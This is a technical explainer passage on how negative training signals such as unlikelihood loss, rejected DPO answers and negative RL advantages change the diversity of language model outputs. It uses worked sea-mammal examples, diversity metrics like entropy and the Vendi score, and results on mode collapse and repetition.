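# How negative training signals change the diversity of language model outputs

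## What are negative training signals, and how is output diversity measured?

Developers train a language model, a program that continues text, partly by giving it examples to imitate and partly by marking what it should avoid. A negative training signal is any part of training that lowers the probability of some output, such as a penalty on a word, a rejected answer in a comparison, a negative reward, or the removal of unwanted examples from the data. Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ from one another, whether to the same prompt or to different ones.

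Negative training signals can change output diversity because a model's probabilities always add up to one, so any probability that training takes from one output must go to others. Diversity increases if that probability spreads across many alternatives and decreases if it goes to the answer that was already most likely. Researchers call a severe loss of diversity mode collapse, where a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of answer although many would be acceptable.

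### From logits to answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_i is the logit of token i. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

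Suppose a user asks for a mammal that lives in the sea and, for simplicity, that each animal is one token. The logits are 1.39 for "dolphin", 0.69 for "whale", and 0 each for "seal" and "shark", and all other tokens have negligible probability. Their exponentials are about 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Sixteen draws would give, on average, 8 dolphins, 4 whales, 2 seals and 2 sharks, and the sharks would be mistakes because sharks are fish.

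A user can change this spread without retraining the model. The temperature setting divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the share of "dolphin" rises from 50 to 73 per cent, and at T = 2 it falls to 37 per cent. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95 per cent. Diversity scores from two models are therefore hard to compare unless the sampling settings match.

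The same arithmetic applies to long answers, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy.

### The stages of training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this method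 to tasks where a program can check whether each answer is right, as in mathematics or coding.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, through these stages. Pretraining used about 6 trillion tokens. The version that reasons at length before answering then trained on roughly 2.3 million worked solutions, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts.

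Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method, uses reinforcement learning to train a model on preferences. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the version used to train its InstructGPT models. Labellers wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs, a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings, and an algorithm called PPO tuned GPT-3 to score well with the reward model. This took less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data used in pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

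Both methods usually keep the policy close to a reference model, a fixed earlier version of the same model. RLHF does this with a KL penalty, which penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For a policy p and a reference q, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

### Four kinds of negative signal

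The most direct signal is a penalty on a token. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2019) introduced one called the unlikelihood loss. At each step, the method lists unwanted tokens and adds −log(1−p) to the loss for each, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This penalty rises steeply as p approaches 1. If "shark" is on the list, it adds 0.13 at a probability of 0.125 and 4.6 at 0.99. The paper aimed to reduce repetition, so its unwanted tokens were those that had already occurred in the text.

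Preference training works on whole responses. Given the chosen answer "dolphin" and the rejected answer "shark", DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ] ),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that governs how tightly the reference model holds the policy. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, relative to where each began. It depends only on the gap between them.

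In reinforcement learning, the negative signal comes from the advantage, which is how much better or worse a response scored than a baseline. If each of the 16 sea-mammal answers earns a reward of 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and the baseline is the average reward of 0.875, each right answer has an advantage of +0.125 and each shark has an advantage of −0.875. One mistake therefore has seven times the weight of one success. On a hard question, where most answers are wrong, each success has a large positive advantage and each failure a small negative one. If all 16 answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

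Removing examples from the training data involves no penalty. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, collected 179 gigabytes of Python files for Codex, an early coding model. They dropped files that were probably machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. A model that fits the remaining files gives such code less probability than it would have without the filtering. Developers can also filter a model's own output by sampling many answers, keeping the best and fine-tuning on those.

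Negative training signals are not entirely distinct from positive ones, because any update that raises one output's probability must lower others. Rewarding "dolphin", for example, also makes "seal" less likely. The term "negative signal" is useful for cases where a person or scoring program has marked an output as unwanted.

Training signals also differ in whose text they apply to. Training is on-policy when it uses responses that the current model has just sampled, and off-policy when the responses come from elsewhere, such as human writers, another model or an old version of the same one. Unlikelihood training can be either. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) explains that the token-level loss takes its unwanted tokens from the training text, while the sequence-level loss penalises phrases that the model repeats in its own continuations. Reinforcement learning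 is usually on-policy, and basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. The difference matters because a penalty's effect depends on how likely its target was. On-policy penalties mostly hit outputs that the model actually produces, while off-policy penalties can hit outputs that it would almost never have produced.

### Measuring the variety of 16 answers

Entropy, the standard measure of spread, equals −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2, the sea-mammal answers have an entropy of 1.75 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of answers, about 3.4, which means the set is about as varied as one with 3.4 equally common animals.

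Counting whole answers in this way doesn't work for long texts, because 16 essays will nearly always be 16 different strings. Researchers often measure the entropy of each next token instead, but that can also mislead. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post about OpenAI's models, recalled a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Its token-level entropy might still have looked ordinary, because there are many ways to word a story that ends in a wedding.

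Distinct n-grams measure how varied the wording is. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. If the answers read "A dolphin", "A whale" and so on, there are 16 two-word runs, 4 of them different, for a score of 0.25. Changing four of the dolphin answers to "Probably dolphins" raises the score to 0.31, although no new animal has appeared. Length also distorts the score, because longer texts reuse common words. Karouzos and colleagues therefore use an adjusted version, EAD, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would give.

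To compare the answers' meanings, researchers turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model that places similar sentences close together. The diversity score is the average distance over all pairs, which is one minus the mean cosine similarity. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. If dolphins and whales have a similarity of 0.6 and any other two different animals have a similarity of 0, the 120 pairs among the 16 answers have an average distance of 0.54.

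Diversity scores based on embeddings depend on how well the embedding captures similarity. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports abandoning OpenAI's embeddings because they gave large distances for answers that were plainly alike. Karouzos and colleagues also compare answers logically, using a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.

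Average distance has another weakness, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out: it flattens as variety grows. With 2, 4 and 8 equally common and unrelated kinds of answer, the expected distance between two random draws is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Their alternative borrows the effective number from ecology, where it counts species, and adjusts it for similarity. It starts from a table K of similarities between all n answers and takes the eigenvalues λ of K/n, which describe how far the answers vary in independent directions. These are never negative and sum to one, so they can stand in for probabilities:

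Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i log λ_i ).

The Vendi Score runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to n, when all n answers are completely dissimilar. For 2, 4 or 8 equally common and unrelated kinds of answer, it gives 2, 4 or 8. If the four animals were unrelated, the sea-mammal answers would score 3.4, which matches the entropy result. Because dolphins and whales are similar, the score is 2.9. Common answers count for more than rare ones, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that adjust this weighting. Again treating the four animals as unrelated, the variant most sensitive to rare answers gives 4, and the one that responds only to the most common answer gives 2.

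Pass@k measures diversity indirectly, through the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For example, two models might each get a quarter of their attempts right on a set of four problems. If one model always solves the same problem and never the others, its Pass@4 is 25 per cent. If the other has a one-in-four chance on each attempt at every problem, its Pass@4 is 68 per cent. The gap comes entirely from how the correct answers are distributed across the problems.

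Chen and colleagues estimate Pass@k by drawing n answers, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n, so the fraction is the share of picks that contain only wrong answers. With 2 right answers out of 16, Pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45 per cent. The tempting shortcut of putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1−p)^k gives 41 per cent, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The formula assumes that the samples are independent draws, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses because some later uses break it.

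Codex solved 28.8 per cent of a set of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 per cent with 100. For a smaller version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100, which fits the idea that variety helps when there are many attempts. A model can raise pass@k by improving either variety or accuracy, so pass@k doesn't measure variety alone.

### When a lower score is an improvement

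None of the diversity measures considers whether an answer is good, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing theirs with a measure of quality. In the sea-mammal example, training might turn the two sharks into dolphins, and further training might turn every answer into dolphins. The first change corrects two wrong answers and the second makes all the answers the same, but diversity scores alone can't show which change improved the answers.

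| | 8 dolphin, 4 whale, 2 seal, 2 shark | 10 dolphin, 4 whale, 2 seal | 16 dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.75 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Distinct two-word runs | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Pass@1 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |

Every diversity score falls at both steps. The first step removes errors and keeps all three correct animals, but the second removes two of them without improving accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues separate these two effects by measuring diversity both over all answers and over the correct ones alone, and they find that the balance between the effects varies widely from task to task. A user may also want uniform answers. If a model estimates that a claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, answering "probably" every time is better than answering "yes" four times in five and "no" the fifth.

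It also matters at what level diversity is measured. A single text can repeat itself, which is the problem unlikelihood training was designed to fix. Separate samples for one prompt can match, as in the table. Answers to different prompts can share a style or an ending, like the stories that all end in a wedding. Models from different companies can also converge on similar answers, so switching between them adds little variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that report narrowing within one prompt, across prompts and across models.

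A gain in diversity at one of these levels need not carry over to another. For example, a model could write 16 lively, unrepetitive stories with the same plot. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, the problem persists partly because readers can see the polish in a single answer but can notice the sameness only across many.

### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

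The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images or other samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) and warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different noise inputs to the same output. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and a collapsed generator covers only some of the peaks in its data.

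Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, such as when several images show the same dog from different angles. It also reproduces a small experiment by Metz and colleagues on data with several clusters. The generator produced one cluster at a time and switched to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it, so rejection changed the output without making it more diverse.

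In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus extended the term "mode collapse" to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post written at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with an earlier base model, davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one answer, often with more than 99 per cent probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the pattern disappeared.

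The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* ended in "due to RLHF", which was wrong. Janus later added a correction after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. A footnote on OpenAI's page from January 2022 had mentioned a "similar but slightly different training method" for the models it offered to customers. Readers of janus's follow-up post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, then found in OpenAI's model index that the method was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and identifies the next model, text-davinci-003, as the one trained with true RLHF.

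So the example that made the term popular came from a model whose known negative signal was filtering. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, however. According to one of those readers, Jan Leike of OpenAI said the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, and text-davinci-002 may have learned its narrow range of outputs from an RLHF model among them.

A direct comparison did not settle the matter either. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found no fixation on 97 in text-davinci-003, and no consistent ordering of the models' entropies across several prompts. One reader objected that, when asked for poetry, text-davinci-003 kept returning to the same greeting-card style and was much harder to steer away from it than its predecessor. Both observations can be true, because the test measured the probabilities of a single number and the reader was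 describing whole poems.

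## What does one penalty do to a model's probabilities?

Training changes a model in small steps. At each step, the software computes the gradient of a loss (its slope with respect to every adjustable number in the model) and moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. Treating the logits as the adjustable numbers lets us calculate how a single penalty changes the probabilities.

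### How a penalty moves the logits

The plainest penalty on a token j uses log p_j as the loss, so each step makes log p_j smaller. A negative reward in reinforcement learning does this, and so does the rejected half of a DPO pair, apart from a multiplier. By the softmax formula, log p_j equals z_j − log Σ_k exp(z_k). Its slope is 1 − p_j with respect to z_j, and −p_i with respect to any other logit z_i. A downhill step therefore gives

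δz_j = −η(1 − p_j), and δz_i = +η p_i for every other token i.

Each other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability that token already has. Those probabilities sum to 1 − p_j, so the rises add up to exactly the size of the fall. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, multiply the same rule by an advantage A, so a reward reverses the signs of these movements.

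Suppose a model answers the sea-mammal question with "dolphin" with probability 0.7, "whale" with 0.2 and "shark" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 using natural logarithms, which make the derivations simpler than base-2 logarithms do. Let η be 1 so the changes are easy to see.

Penalising "dolphin" lowers its logit by 0.3 and raises "whale" by 0.2 and "shark" by 0.1. The probabilities become 0.59 for "dolphin", 0.28 for "whale" and 0.13 for "shark", and entropy rises to 0.93. Penalising "shark", the wrong answer, lowers its logit by 0.9 and raises "dolphin" by 0.7 and "whale" by 0.2. The probabilities become 0.83 for "dolphin", 0.14 for "whale" and 0.02 for "shark", and entropy falls to 0.52. "Whale" loses more than a quarter of its probability, even though it is a correct answer, was not penalised and had its logit raised.

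### The squeezing effect

"Whale" lost ground because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and "dolphin" rose by more. For a small step, ignoring terms of order η², the change in any probability is

δp_i = p_i (δz_i − Σ_k p_k δz_k).

A token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average rise, weighted by probability. For a penalty on j, that average is η(Σ_k p_k² − p_j), so another token i gains only if

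p_i > Σ_k p_k² − p_j.

In the example, the squared probabilities sum to 0.54. When the penalty falls on "shark", an unpenalized answer needs a probability above 0.44 to gain, and only "dolphin" has one. When it falls on "dolphin", the threshold is below zero, so both other answers gain. A small penalty on the most likely token always raises the other tokens' probabilities, because the sum of squares can never exceed the largest probability. A penalty on "whale" sets the threshold at 0.34, so "whale" and "shark" both lose probability. The probabilities become 0.88 for "dolphin", 0.06 for "whale" and 0.07 for "shark", and entropy drops to 0.46, lower than after the penalty on "shark", the rarest answer.

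In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this movement of probability towards the already most likely output the squeezing effect. They prove that a step of any size lowers the penalised token's probability and raises that of the most likely remaining token. If all tokens start out equally likely, the remaining tokens share the gain equally, but if one token has nearly all the probability, almost all the others decline. The threshold below which a token loses probability also rises as p_j falls, so penalising a rarer token lowers the probability of more of the other tokens.

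Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a simulated classifier that has 50 classes, a handful of them likely. A penalty on the most likely class moves its probability to three other likely classes and barely affects the rest. A penalty on a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raises the probability of the most likely class and lowers that of all the others, including those three. The second case is more worrying for language models because most of the tens of thousands of tokens in their vocabularies are nearly impossible at any given point in a text.

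Squeezing only partly explains why entropy fell when "shark" lost probability. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) first consider a simpler change, in which one logit moves and the others stay fixed. The remaining tokens then share the freed probability in proportion to what they already have. If the "shark" logit falls by 0.9 on its own, the probabilities become 0.74, 0.21 and 0.04. "Whale" gains a little, but entropy still falls, to 0.68. Part of the fall in entropy therefore comes from making a rare answer rarer, which is unavoidable when removing the mistake. The rest comes from the unequal rises in the other logits, which removing the mistake does not require.

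Repeating a penalty sharpens the contrast. After three steps against "shark", "dolphin" has a probability of 0.96, "whale" 0.04 and "shark" less than 0.001, and entropy has fallen to 0.16. Repeated steps against "dolphin" first broaden the output and then narrow it. Entropy reaches 1.02 after two steps, when "dolphin" and "whale" are nearly level, but falls to 0.70 after four, when "whale" has a probability of 0.77. The penalty has replaced one dominant output with another, as rejection did in the image-generator experiment by Metz and colleagues.

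### Three shapes of penalty

Minimising log p is not the only way to make a token less likely. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1−p), and a third option is to minimise the probability p itself. By the chain rule, the gradient of the unlikelihood loss is the gradient of log p multiplied by p/(1−p), and the gradient of p is the gradient of log p multiplied by p. Each multiplier is positive and the same for every logit, so all three penalties push in the same direction. What differs is the size of the push. On the penalised logit, with η = 1, it is:

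| Probability of the penalised token | Minimising log p: push of 1−p | Unlikelihood loss: push of p | Minimising p: push of p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Only the log p penalty stays strong on rare tokens. One step against "shark" lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.52 under that penalty, but only to 0.77 under either of the others. The log p penalty also has no natural stopping point, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Training can keep pushing at nearly full strength against a token whose probability is already almost zero, and each step concentrates the remaining probability further. The other two losses approach zero as the token's probability does, and they push against it less and less.

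The same formula gives rare tokens a large influence over an update to a whole response. *GAW-PO* (2026), a preference-training method, sums the absolute values of the slopes of log p with respect to the logits and gets 2(1−p), so a few surprising tokens outweigh the many that the model expected. *GAW-PO* divides by this quantity when it computes the overall direction of a chosen response, so that each token counts about equally. Rejected responses have the same imbalance with the sign reversed, so the update pushes down hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to write.

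The unlikelihood loss, at the other end of the table, penalizes high-probability tokens severely. At a probability of 0.999, it pushes a token down about a thousand times as hard as the log p penalty does. That is reasonable if someone has identified the token as a fault, but risky if the penalty covers every token of a wrong answer, because most of those tokens are ordinary words and grammar that the model predicts with near certainty.

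In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply unlikelihood to whole wrong solutions, with a small weight because large gradients could destabilise training. They choose 50,000 wrong solutions to which the model gave high probability per token, in order to lower those probabilities and raise entropy before reinforcement learning begins. The arithmetic of the penalty supports this choice, but the benefit to problem solving is less clear. The method also trains on correct solutions to which the model gives low probability. Adding the penalty to this training raised average Pass@k from 69.0 to 69.4 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but lowered it from 80.6 to 79.1 per cent for one with 7 billion.

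Unlikelihood usually accompanies ordinary training on the correct next token, which changes its effect on bystanders. The ordinary loss raises the correct token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Welleck and colleagues show that when the two losses have equal weight, the logits of bystanders rise only if the unwanted token's probability is above one half. If it is below one half, they fall, but by less than they would without the penalty.

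### Why it matters where the rejected text comes from

On-policy sampling changes how the average push from a penalty depends on a token's probability. If a model samples its own answers, token j comes up with probability p_j, and each time it does, the log p penalty pushes its logit down by 1 − p_j. The average push per sample is therefore p_j(1 − p_j), the same as the push from minimising p_j itself, because p_j times the gradient of log p_j equals the gradient of p_j.

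If a token with a probability of 0.001 appears in a fixed set of rejected answers, it gets a push of 0.999 every time training reaches that example. If the model has to sample the token first, the same push comes about once in a thousand draws. This makes off-policy negatives riskier, because training can keep penalizing a token that the model has already stopped producing. Ren and Sutherland point out that answers written by people or other models often lie in these unlikely regions, where squeezing is worst. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), attributes the squeezing effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent", which implies that the problem is where the penalty is applied and doesn't rule out well-placed penalties.

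Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analyse the on-policy average and view penalties much more favourably. Their training objective is to minimise the sum of the probabilities of wrong answers. They note that the push of p(1−p), where p is the token's probability, is small for tokens the model is nearly certain of, and that updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. They also describe the freed probability as going to other plausible tokens in line with the probabilities the model already gave them.

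The logits of the other tokens do rise in proportion to their current probabilities, but this gives the leading token more than a proportional share of the probability. In the sea-mammal example, the average on-policy update against "shark" still lowers the probability of "whale" slightly, from 0.200 to 0.195. On-policy sampling makes the squeeze much weaker but doesn't reverse it. Zhu and colleagues' account fits best when the mistake is the model's most likely answer.

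The formula also describes an average over many draws. When a sample contains a rare token, the update for that token has the full strength of 1 − p. A long response will contain some rare tokens, and training usually draws only a few responses per prompt, so individual steps can concentrate probability sharply even if the average effect is mild.

### From logits to entropy

A single formula covers rewards and penalties of every shape. Entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, and because changes in probability must sum to zero, a small step changes it by −Σ δp_i log p_i. Substituting the earlier expression for δp_i gives

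δH ≈ −Σ_i p_i (δz_i − Σ_k p_k δz_k) log p_i = −Cov(log p, δz).

The covariance, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is positive if the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. If the logits of unlikely tokens rise relative to those of likely ones, entropy grows. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove this identity in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* for a model with a separate adjustable logit for every token in every context, adapting an earlier derivation by Liu. They and others have since compared it with real training runs.

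For the penalty on "dolphin", the identity gives a change of +0.14, and the actual change at η = 1 was +0.13. For the penalty on "shark", it gives −0.32, and the actual change was −0.28. The approximation is fairly close even for these very large steps, and it improves as the steps shrink.

There are four cases, because the token can be likely or unlikely and the step can reward or penalise it. Each row shows one step with η = 1, starting from probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (entropy 0.80).

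| Update | Dolphin, whale, shark | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the likely token ("dolphin") | 0.79, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Reward the unlikely token ("shark") | 0.46, 0.22, 0.32 | 1.05 |
| Penalise the likely token ("dolphin") | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Penalise the unlikely token ("shark") | 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.52 |

Rewards and penalties can therefore each increase or decrease the diversity of a model's output.

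Wang and colleagues derive the probability threshold that separates "likely" from "unlikely". When only one logit changes, the threshold is e^(−H), or one divided by the effective number of answers. The example has about 2.2 effective answers, so the threshold is 0.45. For a full gradient step, each token has a score p(H + log p), and a penalty raises entropy only if the penalized token's score exceeds the probability-weighted average score. Zhang and colleagues show that this average is never negative, so the threshold for penalties is usually somewhat higher than e^(−H). For example, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, e^(−H) is 0.40, but a small penalty on the 0.42 token slightly lowers entropy.

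On-policy training averages these cases over everything the model samples. If A_i is the advantage of token i and the average advantage is zero, the expected change in its logit is η p_i A_i, as Cui and colleagues derive. The identity becomes

δH ≈ −η Cov(log p, p·A).

The effect of penalties on diversity depends on whether the better answers are also the likelier ones. If every sampled answer received the same penalty, the expected update would be zero, because each token's losses when sampled would cancel its gains when other tokens were sampled. Penalizing only mistakes broadens the distribution if the mistakes are the likely answers. One average on-policy step would raise entropy from 0.80 to 0.89 if "dolphin" were the wrong answer, but would lower it to 0.77 if "shark" were.

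Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that when a model is already good at its task, its likely answers tend to be right, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls, even if all the training is on-policy. Zhang and colleagues add that sampling contributes to the loss of entropy, because the model samples likely tokens more often, and rewarding those tokens usually narrows the distribution.

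### What the arithmetic leaves out

In a real network, the same parameters produce every logit, so an update aimed at one token in one context also changes others. Ren and Sutherland describe this effect with a matrix that measures the similarity of two examples by the overlap between their gradients. A penalty on "shark" could therefore lower the probability of "whale" if the network represents the two words similarly, or make "shark" less likely in answers about fish, where it would be correct. Petrenko and colleagues give a version of the entropy formula for shared parameters. It sums over pairs of tokens and weights each pair by the overlap of their gradients, so the four simple cases hold reliably only when that overlap is small.

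When parameters are shared, a tiny learning rate also doesn't guarantee a tiny change in the logits. Wang and colleagues argue that the small-step approximation is accurate in practice because learning rates are around one millionth, but their argument treats the logits as the parameters. In Ren and Sutherland's classifier, where training adjusts only the last layer, the effective step on the logits is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the network's internal feature vector, and that squared length can be large. Even small changes accumulate over thousands of steps.

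A whole response can be unlikely even when every token in it is likely. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its overall probability is about 1 in 38,000. A penalty on the response lowers the probability of all 100 tokens, even if only one of them is wrong, and at each position the lost probability moves to other possible tokens.

Preference training pairs each penalty with a reward, and the two can cancel for tokens that are neither rewarded nor penalized. If the chosen answer is "dolphin", the rejected answer is "shark" and each is a single token, the reward lowers the logit of "whale" by η times its probability and the penalty raises it by the same amount, so only the logits of "dolphin" and "shark" change. With longer answers, the cancellation holds through the first word where the responses differ. After that, the reward and the penalty act in different contexts,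 and Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate where those contexts are dissimilar.

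## Do losses that penalise particular words or texts make writing more varied?

Penalising a likely token usually spreads probability out, while penalising an unlikely one concentrates it. A model that keeps repeating a word gives that word a high probability, so repetition is a promising target for penalties. Unlikelihood training made individual texts much less repetitive. Penalising whole texts, which developers do to make a model forget them, has worked less well, and the simplest version can leave a model repeating a single word.

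### The repetition problem

Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They had it continue passages by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Given a sentence listing the languages in a song, the model wrote "Portuguese" over and over. On average, 44 per cent of the four-word runs in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6 per cent in human text.

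Ordinary training does little to prevent repetition, because it rewards the model for giving a high probability to the next word of a human text and never scores text that the model writes itself. Even when the model was predicting the next word of real articles, its top guess repeated one of the previous 128 words 62 per cent of the time, compared with only 49 per cent for the actual next word.

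### Penalising words already used

The token-level unlikelihood loss penalises the model for giving probability to any word that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. When the model is trained to predict the last word of "The dolphin is a mammal", the penalty applies to "the", "dolphin", "is" and "a". The loss penalises common words most often, so it also discourages their overuse. The model can still use them, because ordinary training rewards "the" wherever "the" is correct.

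For the sequence-level loss, the model reads 50 words of a real article and greedily writes 100 more. Training then penalises each word that belongs to a repeated run of words. Welleck and colleagues added this as a short final stage of 1,500 updates, about half of which were ordinary training updates. They tested each loss alone and the two together, using greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several partial texts (ten here) and extends the most probable ones.

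| Training | Repeated four-word runs, greedy | Repeated four-word runs, beam | Different words used, greedy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.442 | 0.523 | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 0.283 | 0.336 | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 0.137 | 0.019 | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 0.006 | 19,800 | – |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A value of 25 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words. The two penalties together raised perplexity by about 4 per cent, a small loss compared with the fall in repetition.

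The paper's headline figure, a 97 per cent reduction in repetition, compares the penalised model under beam search (0.013) with the ordinary model under greedy decoding (0.442). The reduction is still large when both models use the same decoding method. It is 87 per cent with greedy decoding and slightly over 97 per cent with beam search, which makes the ordinary model even more repetitive.

Readers also tended to prefer the model with both penalties. When continuations were written with beam search, crowdworkers chose it over the ordinary model 82 per cent of the time. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling instead, the figure was 59 per cent, which was not statistically significant, although language researchers preferred the penalised model in 30 of 36 comparisons.

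### Why the penalty suits loops

When training combines the penalty with the ordinary loss, the logit of a bystander token i, which is neither correct nor unwanted, moves in proportion to

−p_i [ 1 − α p/(1−p) ],

where p is the unwanted token's probability and α is the weight on the penalty. With α = 1, the direction changes at p = 0.5. If p is 0.2, the bystander's logit falls by 0.75p_i, and if p is 0.9, it rises by 8p_i. The penalty therefore raises the alternatives most strongly when the model is nearly certain to repeat itself.

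The threshold of one half applies when there is a single unwanted token. When there are several, their values of p/(1−p) add up, so two unwanted tokens with a probability of 0.4 each are enough to raise the bystanders' logits. A bystander's probability can also rise while its logit falls, if the unwanted token's logit falls further.

A side experiment suggests that the penalty can reduce repetition without targeting repeated words. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10 per cent of the words in the model's own continuations, repetition under greedy decoding fell from 0.429 to 0.253 on their validation set. Greedy text consists entirely of the model's top choices, so even random penalties apply to likely words. Penalising a random 90 per cent, however, left repetition at 0.434 and halved the number of different words, from 10,600 to 5,300. This damage did not appear with beam search,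 and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Less repetition within a text is not more variety between texts

Greedy decoding gives the same continuation every time, so the greedy results can't show whether separate samples for one prompt would differ. They measure repetition within a text and the vocabulary used across many prompts, and a penalty can reduce repetition while also narrowing vocabulary. When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with the sequence-level penalty, the proportion of repeated four-word runs was 0.042, compared with 0.460 after ordinary fine-tuning. The number of different words among the model's top predictions was also slightly lower, at 11,300 compared with 11,800.

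Sampling also removes most of the repetition without any penalty. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the ordinary Wikitext model had a repetition score of only 0.015. Training with both penalties reduced this to 0.0007, well below the human level. It also raised the number of different words from 26,900 to 32,400, further from the 19,800 in the human texts, so the added variety was not an improvement if the aim was to match human writing.

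### From repetition to dialogue

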